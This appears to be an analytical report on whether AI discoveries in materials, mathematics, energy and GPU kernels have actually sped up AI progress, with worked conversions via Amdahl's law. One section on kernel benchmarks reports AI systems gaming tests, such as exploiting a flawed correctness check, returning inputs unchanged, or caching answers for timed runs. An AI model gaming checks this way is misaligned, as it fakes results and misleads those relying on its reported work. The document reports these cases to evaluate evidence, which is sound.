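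A material that never touches a transistor can skip much of the integration stage. Coolants, thermal pastes and some packaging materials don't have to survive hundreds of manufacturing steps, and an operator can test them on finished machines.

In May 2025 Microsoft reported that its Discovery platform had taken about 200 hours to find a candidate liquid for cooling data centres by immersion. The company wanted to avoid PFAS, a group of persistent chemicals that many such coolants contain. Chemists made the liquid in under four months, and Microsoft showed a computer running while submerged in it. A data-centre operator would still want to know whether the liquid damages seals or circuit boards over several years, and a chemical company would have to make it by the tonne.

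The main cases had reached these stages when their developers reported them:

| Case | Furthest stage reported | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GNoME (2023) | Prediction | Few candidates are clearly new and useful |
| A-Lab (2023) | Synthesis | Leeman and colleagues found no new materials |
| MatterGen (2025) | Measured property | The compound was probably already known |
| Microsoft's coolant (2025) | Working prototype | Long-term reliability and production at scale |

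None of them had reached volume production at that point. This is weak evidence that AI can't help, because so little time has passed. If GNoME had predicted a perfect transistor material in 2023, and it took as long to reach processors as hafnium oxide did, it would arrive in 2034, or in 2043 if it took Yang's average time. A company might also use an AI-found material without announcing it, since the recipe is often worth more as a secret.

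The delay still matters for forecasts of the next few years, whatever its cause. Materials that AI discovers now can hardly have contributed to the AI chips of 2026. Forecasters who expect these materials to accelerate AI before 2030 need to argue either that AI will shorten integration and production as well as discovery, or that the gains will come from coolants and other materials that are easier to put into use.

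### The paper MIT disowned

For about six months, one paper seemed to provide much better evidence than any of these cases. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. It described a large American company that gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, in an effectively random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

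The paper was attractive because of its design. Random timing would separate the effect of AI from the ability of the scientists who chose to use it, and failing to do this is the main weakness of most adoption studies. The paper also followed discoveries through patents to prototypes, so it appeared to measure several links of the chain in one company. The gain shrank from 44% for discoveries to 17% for prototypes, a plausible drop given the losses between stages.

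The paper also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the weakest third gained little, supposedly because the best could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing. Most of the scientists said they enjoyed their work less. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of the best-known economists of technology, praised the paper publicly, and newspapers and researchers cited it widely before any journal had accepted it.

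In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who alerted MIT. After an internal review, MIT announced in May that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and from consideration at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Toner-Rodgers had left MIT by then. The university cited privacy rules and did not publish its review, so outsiders don't know exactly what it found.

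The 44% figure should be dropped altogether, because even halving it to be cautious would treat it as a measurement. Forecasts and reviews that relied on it should drop it too, including those that cite it only through another source. MIT's decision is not evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists, since unreliable data can't support a conclusion in either direction.

The loss is greatest for the link between discovery and products. GNoME and A-Lab had no comparison group of scientists working without AI, and their results stop well short of a product. Estimating how much AI speeds up materials research now requires combining gains from separate stages, such as simulations that run four times as fast or an etching recipe that costs half as much to find. Multiplying those gains would overstate the total, because the stages come one after another.

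## Auditing the cases in science, mathematics and energy

Advances in chip-making can benefit AI fairly directly, but AI's own contribution to them is hard to isolate. When an AI system proves a mathematical conjecture that specialists had worked on for decades, its contribution is clear because ordinary software couldn't have done the same, but it is hard to see how the theorem could improve an AI input.

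There are plenty of theorems to check. On one night in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reported. Another complexity theorist, Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, adds that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and used roughly three hours of heavy computing for each one it solved. The main AI-driven results of 2025 and 2026 could reach AI by these routes:

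| Route | Examples | Furthest step reported |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms that AI developers or chip designers could run | Matrix multiplication, satisfiability, linear programming, spanning trees | Proofs, with no reported use in AI |
| Verified proofs as training data | The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Smaller collections of proofs have made models better at proving theorems |
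| Energy supply | AlphaEvolve's work on power grids | A test result |
| No clear route | Protein design | Working proteins |

Some of the most celebrated theorems can't supply an algorithm because they show that none exists. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that the permanent, a close relative of the determinant, has no compact formula of a certain kind. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this a central algebraic analogue of the P≠NP conjecture. Such a proof may save people from looking for a fast method, and it can serve as training data, but it doesn't speed up any computation.

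Protein design uses up AI inputs instead of supplying them. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a project in which the company's model, Claude, could spend up to $10,000 on each target molecule, equivalent to about 2,500 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. Claude later rewrote more than 30 biology models so that they ran about four times as fast on average. That would free chips for other work only if biologists didn't respond by designing four times as many proteins. The skill of making programs run faster can also be applied to AI development, but the proteins can contribute to it only through the money they earn.

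### Why a faster algorithm may not be faster

Computer scientists usually judge an algorithm by how its number of steps grows as the input gets larger, ignoring constant factors. Suppose one method takes n² steps and a new one takes a million times n. The new method is better in theory but slower on every input smaller than a million. Extreme cases are called galactic algorithms, because nobody could ever run them on an input large enough for them to be faster. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, traces the practice of judging algorithms by growth rate to a 1965 paper by Jack Edmonds, who worried that a rigid criterion could discourage useful methods.

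Better matrix multiplication could speed up AI as directly as any advance could, since it makes up most of the arithmetic in training and running a language model. The school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice reduces the 4×4 count to 49. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, which Google DeepMind describes as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting.

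The entries can themselves be large blocks of numbers, so the saving compounds. A matrix 4,096 numbers wide can be split into a 4×4 grid six times over. Using 48 multiplications instead of Strassen's 49 at each split reduces the total by 12% (1 − (48/49)⁶).

But AI chips don't normally use even Strassen's method, because it replaces multiplications with extra additions, which require moving more data. An H100 can do roughly 300 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. Adding two blocks of two-byte numbers moves six bytes per entry, so it takes as long as about 1,800 operations per entry. Strassen's method needs 18 such additions to avoid one block multiplication, which takes two operations per entry for each row in the block. The method therefore saves time only when blocks have more than about 16,000 rows, meaning matrices more than 32,000 wide. Most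 matrices in language models are smaller than that on at least one side, although engineers can lower the threshold by merging the additions into other steps. Moving from 49 multiplications to 48 would add little even where Strassen's method is faster.

Another drawback of AlphaEvolve's version was that it used complex numbers. AI models use real numbers, and one complex multiplication takes at least three real multiplications. Within weeks, the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic found an equivalent method without complex numbers, but the overhead of moving data remains.

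This result is separate from the faster kernel for training Gemini that Google DeepMind announced at the same time. The kernel's speed-up came from a better way of dividing a large matrix multiplication into pieces that suit the chip, and it did not depend on the improvement to Strassen's algorithm.

One of OpenAI's October proofs goes much further in theory, showing that the number of steps needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows barely faster than n^2.25, down from a previous record of about n^2.37. For matrices 10,000 wide, the change in exponent alone would cut the number of steps by a factor of three. But the record-setting methods of recent decades have all been galactic, meaning they are faster only for matrices too large to be used in practice, and the exponent doesn't show whether the new one is too.

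Other gains would be negligible even without large constants. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a method for computing Fourier transforms, which are common in signal processing, in fewer than the classic n log n steps. Aaronson writes the new bound as n(log n)^0.9999999999999. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than one step in a trillion. In the same week, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman used an idea from an Anthropic model to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network in n^2.9995 steps. Many researchers had believed that n³ was essentially the limit. On a network with a million points, the saving is 0.7%.

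### Satisfiability and the checking of chips

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some setting of on/off switches obeys every rule in a list. In the version called 3-SAT, each rule gives positions for three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its given position. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with a method whose number of steps grows more slowly than any exponential, roughly as e^(n/√log n) according to Aaronson's summary.

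Progress here could plausibly speed up AI. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, points out that practical problems in chip design and scheduling can be turned into satisfiability problems. Engineers do this when verifying chips, for example to prove that two versions of a circuit always behave alike.

The new method can't help them. The best earlier guarantee for 3-SAT was about 1.307ⁿ steps. Ignoring constants, the new formula gives fewer steps only above about a million switches, and at that size both formulas give more than 10^100,000 steps. The actual algorithm does worse than its formula suggests. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the proof that even the better of the algorithm's two versions tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 switches and rules. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the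 universe has about 80. Other researchers soon posted simpler refutations, which may have lower thresholds.

Engineers already solve many satisfiability problems with millions of switches, because real circuits have regular structure that their software exploits. AI has improved this software too, with less publicity. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), Cunxi Yu and colleagues at Nvidia had language-model agents repeatedly rewrite the best solvers from a 2024 competition. The rewritten programs beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition. The result has no theoretical importance, but it is much closer to an AI input than the refutation is, because chip companies could use a faster solver immediately. The missing evidence is a comparison on real verification jobs, which differ from competition problems.

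### Linear programming and spanning trees

A linear program finds the cheapest plan that stays within a set of limits, when the cost and the limits are weighted sums. Grid operators use such programs to schedule power stations, and a data-centre company could use one to assign jobs to buildings. Researchers already had methods whose number of steps grows moderately with the size of the problem, but also with the number of digits in its data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm whose number of steps does not depend on the number of digits. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, counts it among the major recent advances in linear programming.

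Suppose two problems have the same number of variables and limits, but one uses 3-digit numbers and the other 300-digit numbers. The old guarantees allowed many more steps for the second problem, while the new one allows the same number for both. Ordinary software keeps only about 16 digits, so practical users rarely meet the difficulty this improvement addresses. The 80-year-old simplex method is also already fast. "It has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast," Huiberts told Quanta Magazine in *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025).

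On the same day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many steps the simplex method might need in the worst case. Huiberts thinks the result has limited practical relevance. The smallest example the proof constructs has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and commercial versions of the simplex method use tricks that the mathematical model leaves out.

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight, such as length, that connects every point in a network. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method whose number of steps is directly proportional to the number of links. According to Aaronson, they credit the main ideas to an OpenAI model and describe their own work as checking and simplifying. The fastest earlier method without random choices was slower by a factor that grows without limit, but very slowly.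 Cristian, in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?*, notes that this factor is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. *A Randomized Linear-Time Algorithm for Finding Minimum Spanning Trees* (1993) had already achieved the same proportional growth using random choices, so users who don't mind randomness gain nothing in theory either. Chip design software uses these trees to estimate wire length, but most wires connect only a handful of points, and any method is fast at that size.

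| Result | Gain in theory | Gain at practical sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 matrices (2025) | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | Probably none, because of data movement |
| 3-SAT (October 2026) | Slower than exponential growth | None; the method tries every setting |
| Linear programming (November 2026) | Steps don't depend on digits | None shown; existing methods are fast |
| Spanning trees (November 2026) | Removes a slowly growing factor | At most fourfold, before any overhead |

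None of the four has a reported use in training or running AI models, or in designing chips. In October, Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's first batch of results either. He argued that critics who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics becomes useful, since people must first absorb the new ideas and then find other uses for them.

The history of linear programming supports his argument. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found the first method whose running time was guaranteed to grow only moderately with the size of the problem, but it was too slow to use. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar found a fast method with a similar guarantee, and commercial software still uses its descendants. AI might shorten such a gap considerably. So the lack of applications within weeks of these proofs shows little about their value in 2030, but it does mean that they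 have not sped up AI so far.

### Algorithms tested at real sizes

Less famous work has better evidence of usefulness because researchers tested it on problems of realistic size. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, asked language models to write algorithms for managing stock, controlling queues and choosing which products to offer. The strongest model matched or beat the best existing method on almost all the problems tested, even when it had to commit to an algorithm before seeing the problems. Queue control resembles scheduling jobs in a data centre, so similar methods might help there, though Baek didn't test that.

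Google has tried this route. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines, and Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the rule had been in use for over a year and continuously recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Although the rule doesn't prove a theorem, it has done more for AI's supply of computation than any of the four results in the table.

### How proofs become training data

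A mathematical proof can improve AI even if nobody applies the theorem. Proof-checking languages such as Lean let people write a proof as a program, which a small, trusted piece of software then accepts or rejects. This gives AI developers a large supply of difficult reasoning that a machine can mark correctly with very little computation, and such supplies are rare.

Training usually repeats a cycle. The model tries to prove many statements, the checker discards the failed proofs, and the developers train the model on the successful ones. The improved model then proves some statements it could not prove before. The cycle needs statements that the model proves only some of the time, because it learns almost nothing from those it always proves and gets no successful proofs to train on from those it never proves.

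*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), by Stanislas Polu and colleagues at OpenAI, is the cleanest evidence that this works. With the same amount of computing power, they solved far more problems by alternating between searching for proofs and training on the results than by letting a fixed model keep searching. The alternating method needed the problem statements but no human-written proofs of them.

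Later projects did this on a much larger scale. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, translated competition problems into Lean and trained a small model on 8 million statements with proofs. In *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024), Huajian Xin and colleagues reported that the model solved 46% of a standard set of problems with 64 attempts at each, compared with 23% for the much larger GPT-4. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from about 80 million translated statements and helped reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

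The supply of such proofs is now growing quickly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. Lean's main human-written library had about 2 million lines in 2025. Line count is a crude measure, since AI-written proofs can be long-winded and a model learns less from proofs it already finds easy. The intermediate theorems are probably worth more for training than Fermat's Last Theorem itself, which is a single example. Anthropic has not reported how training on this proof affects its models.

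As with formal proofs about circuits, the checker doesn't verify that the statement is the right one. If someone translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, the model can be rewarded for proving something trivial.

Whether this closes the loop depends on how far the skill carries over to AI research. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), by Maggie Huan and colleagues, examined more than 20 models trained to reason about mathematics and found that most gained little in other areas. In experiments that trained a single base model only on mathematical data, the versions rewarded for correct answers also improved at other tasks, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at them. Learning from a proof checker is closer to the reward method, so this result is mildly encouraging, although the study used ordinary mathematics rather than Lean.

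Developers also have alternatives to formally verified proofs. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. A laboratory could measure what verified proofs add by training two copies of a model with equal computing power, one with the proofs and one with other reasoning problems in their place, and comparing them on programming and research tasks. Verified proofs are the most promising way for mathematics to speed up AI, but without such a test nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they contribute.

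### Has AI produced more electricity for AI?

Grid operators have to decide how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any line. The full version of this problem, called AC optimal power flow, includes the physics of alternating current and is slow to solve exactly. A neural network can estimate a solution almost instantly, but the estimate is useful only if it is feasible, meaning it stays within all the limits. Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that AlphaEvolve had increased the share of cases in which such a network found a feasible solution from 14% to over 88%.

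If every failure requires a slow correction by conventional software, the number of corrections falls from 86 in 100 to fewer than 12, a large gain. But the baseline was Google's earlier neural network, not the software that grid operators use, and a feasible solution isn't necessarily the cheapest. Google DeepMind doesn't mention any use on a working grid. Better scheduling of power stations also adds capacity only indirectly, by making fuller use of existing lines and generators.

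The best example of AI making more power available to computers is from 2016, when DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by 40%, and the site's total overhead by 15%. Suppose a site draws 112 megawatts, of which 100 go to computers and 12 to overhead. Cutting the overhead by 15% would leave room for about 1.6% more computers on the same connection. Google can't repeat this gain many times, because even removing the overhead entirely would leave room for only 12% more computers at such a site.

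Newer projects aim to connect data centres to the grid sooner. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 AI chips by a quarter for three hours while the grid was under strain. A utility might agree to connect a data centre earlier if the centre can reduce its demand like this. PJM, the largest American grid operator, began working with Google in 2025 on AI tools to process requests for new connections. Long connection queues delay many power projects, so faster processing could matter more than a better solution to the power-flow problem.

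As of late 2026, no AI-driven advance appears to have added a measurable amount of generation or grid capacity for data centres. The new supply has come from ordinary construction, which AI companies have paid for.

### Do scientists who use AI discover more?

Individual cases can't show whether AI speeds up science as a whole, so some researchers have studied publication records. The largest study is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They used a language model to find papers that relied on AI tools among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, and checked its labels against human experts' labels. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and began leading research projects 1.37 years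 earlier. AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

Scientists who adopt AI, like companies that do, may have been more productive anyway. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 scientists work in well-funded laboratories and publish six papers a year each, while the other 800 publish one each. AI has no effect on anyone's output, but 60% of the first group and 10% of the second use it. The users then average 4 papers a year and the others 1.5, so AI users appear 2.7 times as productive.

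A second problem arises if anyone with at least one AI-assisted paper counts as a user. If each paper has a 10% chance of involving AI, a scientist with ten papers has a 65% chance of counting as a user, compared with 10% for a scientist with one. Prolific scientists would be overrepresented among users even if they had no special interest in AI. The threefold difference is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI helps a scientist.

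In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues instead followed the same people over time. They searched about 2 million preprints for signs of AI-written text and compared each author's output before and after those signs first appeared. Output rose by about a third on a server used mainly by physicists and computer scientists, and by more than half on servers for biology and social science. This method removes fixed differences in talent and funding, although people may start using AI just when they have several papers to finish. The gains are much smaller than the threefold gap in the *Nature* study, which suggests that selection explains a good part of that gap, though the two studies also measure different uses of AI.

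Even a real rise in the number of papers is weak evidence of faster science. Language models make papers easier to write, so output can grow without any change in what researchers find out. In a sign of this, Kusumegi and colleagues found that polished, complex prose used to go with better papers, but among AI-assisted manuscripts it went with a lower chance of publication. Paper counts also depend on how people divide up their results, and OpenAI's October release contained almost two manuscripts for every problem solved.

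Paper counts are even weaker evidence of a feedback loop. The *Nature* study covers fields such as medicine and geology, where most discoveries don't affect any input to AI. The narrowing of topics could matter more than the rise in output. Hao and colleagues found that AI draws research towards areas with plenty of data, but the data most useful for improving AI hardware belong to chip-makers, who rarely share them. If scientists choose topics with public data, AI could greatly increase the number of papers while moving effort away from the problems that limit AI.

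## Converting a local gain into faster AI progress

Nobody can convert a count of papers into AI progress, but a measured gain in a chip or a program does allow a rough conversion. It takes six steps:

1. Find the size of the local gain and the baseline behind it.
2. Find how much of the whole system the improved part accounts for.
3. Combine the two into a change in computation per dollar or per watt.
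4. Estimate how much AI progress depends on that input.
5. Allow for the delay before AI developers benefit.
6. Ask whether the gain can recur.

Companies usually publish the first number and leave out the second, which often matters more.

### How a 23% gain became 1%

AlphaEvolve provides the most complete public example. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that it had made an important matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut the time needed to train Gemini by 1%. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, connects the two figures:

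overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original running time spent on the improved part, and s is how many times as fast that part becomes. The rest of the running time, 1 − p, stays the same.

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time. For that to shorten total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it (0.01/0.19). Because the 1% is rounded, the true share could be from about 3% to 8%. If it was 5%, even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only 5%.

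Other kernels matter much more. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at Meta that cut a kernel's running time from 32 milliseconds to 14. The model then trained 25% faster, which implies that the old kernel had taken up about 36% of training time. The old kernel was a weak baseline, since it ran half as fast on Meta's AMD chips as on comparable Nvidia ones. The model ranks content for users, so the gain helps AI research only if Meta uses the freed chips for that research.

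The second step is different for the rule that AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are idle. The rule leaves fewer machines in this state, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. That figure already covers the whole fleet, so there is no need to apply Amdahl's law, but AI's share of the benefit is unknown. AI development may have gained less than 0.7%, because the rule balances ordinary processors against memory and Google's fleet also runs search, email and video.

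### From computation to days of progress

To judge whether 1% is a lot, we can compare it with how fast the same input improves anyway:

days gained = 365 × ln(1 + gain) / ln(1 + annual growth)

If hardware improves 35% a year, 1% more computation equals 12 days of hardware progress. But the computation used in leading training runs grows fivefold a year, so the same 1% equals only about two days of that growth.

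Measuring progress by AI ability gives a similar result. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 6.5 points when effective computation grows 2.7-fold, so 1% more computation adds about 0.065 points. The frontier has been rising 14 points a year, and at that rate 0.065 points takes a little under two days. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, a 0.7% gain, would bring progress forward by about one day even if AI development received its full share of that gain. These conversions count only the direct effect of training with more computation, not any discoveries that come from running more experiments.

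The delay was short in both cases because Google could install the changes on machines it already had.

Both are level gains. Google DeepMind describes the recovery of resources as continuous, meaning that Google always has 0.7% more usable capacity than it would otherwise have. The advantage would still be 0.7% after ten years. Similarly, each later training run that uses the new kernel takes less time than it would have with the old one, but the savings don't compound from one run to the next.

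Ten separate 1% gains a year would raise annual growth in computation per dollar from 35% to 49%, and there is some evidence that gains are arriving steadily. In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in TPU design. AlphaEvolve had also taken two days to find better rules for choosing which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Other gains, such as a 20% cut in unnecessary writing by one of Google's databases, were in storage and hardly affect AI training. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so outsiders can't tell whether the 1% gain has recurred.

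### What a smaller matrix unit is worth

Estimating how much a circuit improvement speeds up AI progress takes more assumptions. One example is the cut of about 10% in the standard-cell area of Jalapeño's matrix unit. If the matrix unit fills 30% of the die (the piece of silicon that holds the chip) and the whole unit shrinks by 10%, the change frees 3% of the die. But OpenAI hasn't published the unit's share of the die, and the unit contains more than standard cells, so the whole unit may not shrink by 10%.

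If OpenAI makes the die 3% smaller, each wafer holds about 3% more chips. That gain equals 37 days of progress if hardware improves 35% a year, or four weeks at the 49% a year that Epoch AI found for AI chips. On the capabilities index, it equals about five days of progress.

The answer also depends on what limits the supply of computation:

- **Factory capacity.** The full 3% counts, because the same wafers yield more chips.
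- **Money.** The gain is smaller, because a buyer also pays for memory, networking and buildings. If the die makes up a fifth of the total cost, computation per dollar rises by only 0.6%, which is worth about a week of hardware progress.
- **Electricity.** A smaller circuit helps only if it also uses less power.

OpenAI could instead keep the die the same size and fill the free space with more matrix hardware, which would raise the chip's peak matrix arithmetic by 11% (30/27). That would help most when the chip processes a user's prompt, a stage OpenAI describes as limited by computation. It would help much less when the chip generates the answer, because memory speed is the main limit then.

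### Does a shorter design cycle raise the growth rate?

A faster design process could matter far more than a smaller circuit, because it might raise the growth rate of chip performance. Suppose a company releases a new chip every two years, and each chip is 82% better than the last, which is equivalent to 35% a year. If AI lets the company release a chip every year, and each one is still 82% better, the growth rate doubles, and performance doubles every 14 months instead of every 28.

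The difficulty is that much of each generation's improvement comes from denser manufacturing processes and faster memory, which suppliers develop on their own schedules. A chip that follows its predecessor by one year can use only one year of that progress. The following table shows how much this matters:

| What AI changes | Time between chips | Gain per chip | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
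| Nothing | 2 years | 82% | 35% |
| Chips come twice as often, each with the full gain | 1 year | 82% | 82% |
| Chips come twice as often, but half the gain depends on suppliers | 1 year | 57% | 57% |
| Chips come twice as often, but all the gain depends on suppliers | 1 year | 35% | 35% |
| Each chip is ready nine months sooner, but chips come no more often | 2 years | 82% | 35% |

(In the third case, "half" means half of the compounded growth.) Even 57% may be optimistic. It assumes engineers can find good design ideas twice as often, but hardware research gets harder as hardware improves.

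In the last case, customers get every chip nine months earlier, so at any time they have hardware about 25% better than they otherwise would. This lead stays constant, though it is easy to mistake for faster growth. This case may be the most realistic, because companies work on several generations at once, so the time needed to design one chip does not determine how often new chips appear. OpenAI, for example, was already far into work on the second Jalapeño before the first had reached its data centres.

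Designing chips more often doesn't create more factories, so the number of wafers stays the same. Researchers should record the time between successive chips and the improvement each one brings to find out whether AI has raised the growth rate. A single fast project like Jalapeño isn't enough to measure either one.

### How much do AI-written kernels help?

Kernels reach AI development much sooner than new chips do. OpenAI reports that, for selected blocks of the open-weight language model GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions written by human experts on Jalapeño, a new chip. OpenAI adds that these figures don't apply to the full model. If the selected blocks took 40% of the running time, the full model would run 15% to 22% faster. The experts had also had little time to tune their versions because the chip was new.

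Some reported speed-ups are false. In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced kernels up to 100 times as fast as standard ones. Import AI (2025) reported that some were bogus, because Sakana's system had found a flaw in the test code that let it avoid the correctness check. Sakana admitted this and apologised in a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

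AI systems still game tests of kernel speed. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a kernel had to replace negative numbers with zero. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its inputs unchanged, passed the test and scored a 374-fold speed-up. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), from Nvidia, flagged 14.5% of an AI optimiser's submissions for gaming the test. One trick was to calculate the answer once, save it and return the saved copy during timed runs.

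A real speed-up can still mislead if the baseline is slow. The standard KernelBench test compares AI-written kernels with PyTorch, the usual software for building neural networks, but leaves off a setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster on modern chips. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues turned the setting on and added tests to catch cheating, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. The model had five attempts at each problem but, unlike an agent, it couldn't measure its kernels and revise them.

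Agents do better. In METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), an agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini made programs run 1.8 times as fast on average, and choosing the best result from several models raised this to 2.0. The speed-up saved more money than the AI cost if the program ran for more than about 27 hours on an H100 chip. But METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, started from simple PyTorch code. It estimated that leading laboratories spend about five engineer-years optimising each model design, and concluded that its agent was unlikely to help them.

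By 2026 agents could also beat some code that experts had optimised. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that agents substantially outperformed kernels from FlashInfer, a specialised library for running language models, although people had to redirect them when they got stuck. Results vary with the task and the agent's tools. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), six leading coding agents reached at most about 10% of the hardware's maximum speed on operations from a working system. A more specialised agent presented in the same paper matched or beat hand-tuned kernels in a case study.

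The gains shrink as the tests cover more of a system, as Amdahl's law predicts. Poddar (2026), in *KernelOPT*, found average speed-ups of 2.54x for single operations, 1.84x for short sequences of operations and 1.37x for whole models, counting only the problems that improved by more than 3%. Large models also run on many chips at once, and Together AI notes that communication between chips can take over 20% of the time needed to produce an answer. If it takes exactly 20%, doubling the speed of everything else makes the whole only 1.67 times as fast. In Together AI's test of kernels that handle this communication, the best model solved fewer than a third of the 87 problems.

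*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on complete systems. It tested seven AI agents on 20 tasks, giving them up to eight hours to speed up the training or running of a model on up to 32 chips. The agents started from the official instructions for each system. Separate software measured the speed and checked that the model's quality had not fallen. GPT-6 Astra's median speed-up was 1.33×, and 66% of all results were more than 10% faster than the starting point. One submission ran 25% faster but scored zero because it failed the quality check.

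A 33% gain across all of a leading laboratory's computation would equal about seven weeks of progress on the capabilities index. Such a laboratory would probably gain less, because its engineers have already improved on the official instructions. Wu and colleagues ran each agent only once per task, so small differences between models mean little, but the finding that agents can speed up complete systems seems reliable.

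The hardware limits how far these gains can recur. Wu and colleagues calculated the highest speed each system could reach in theory, and the official versions ran at between 2% and 70% of it. A system running at 30% of its limit can become at most 3.3 times as fast, which equals about four years of hardware progress at 35% a year. That is a large gain, but a laboratory can achieve it only once on a given chip and model.

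New chips and models need new kernels, and Lin and colleagues argue that human engineers can't keep up indefinitely with the pace of new hardware features. AI may therefore be most useful for getting each new chip to run efficiently within weeks instead of months. This work recurs with each generation, but it doesn't necessarily raise the growth rate. If software reaches 60% of the hardware's limit every time, performance grows only as fast as that limit does.

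### How an inference chip can speed up research

Jalapeño is for inference only, but it could still help develop new models, because reinforcement learning includes a great deal of inference. The model has to generate many attempts at each problem, and Wu and colleagues point out that generating them faster shortens the whole training cycle. If generating attempts takes 60% of the cycle and a new chip does it 1.7 times as fast, the cycle runs 1.33 times as fast.

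AI agents that write code or plan experiments also run on inference chips. They take many steps in sequence, so delays at each step add up. OpenAI measured response times on Jalapeño that were 1.7 to 3.6 times shorter than on the Nvidia systems. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for an experiment to finish would gain little from faster responses.

A more efficient inference chip can also free power for research. Suppose a data centre has 100 megawatts and uses half for customers and half for research. If new inference chips do 1.7 times as much work per watt, the company can serve the same customers with 29 megawatts, which leaves 71 for research instead of 50, an increase of 41%. The company would have to buy more research chips to use that power, and it might prefer to serve more customers. Either way, it won't benefit until OpenAI has installed Jalapeño in large numbers.

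### A template for new announcements

A reader can put the same questions to any new announcement. Two of the cases above are filled in as examples:

| Question | Kernel for training Gemini | AI-written Jalapeño kernels |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the local gain, and over what baseline? | 1.23 times as fast as Google's earlier version | 1.5–1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts |
| What share of the whole does it affect? | About 5% of training time | Not published |
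| How much does computation per dollar or watt improve? | About 1% | 15–22% for GPT-OSS, if the share is 40% |
| How much AI progress is that worth? | About two days | Unknown; depends on how much of OpenAI's work runs on Jalapeño |
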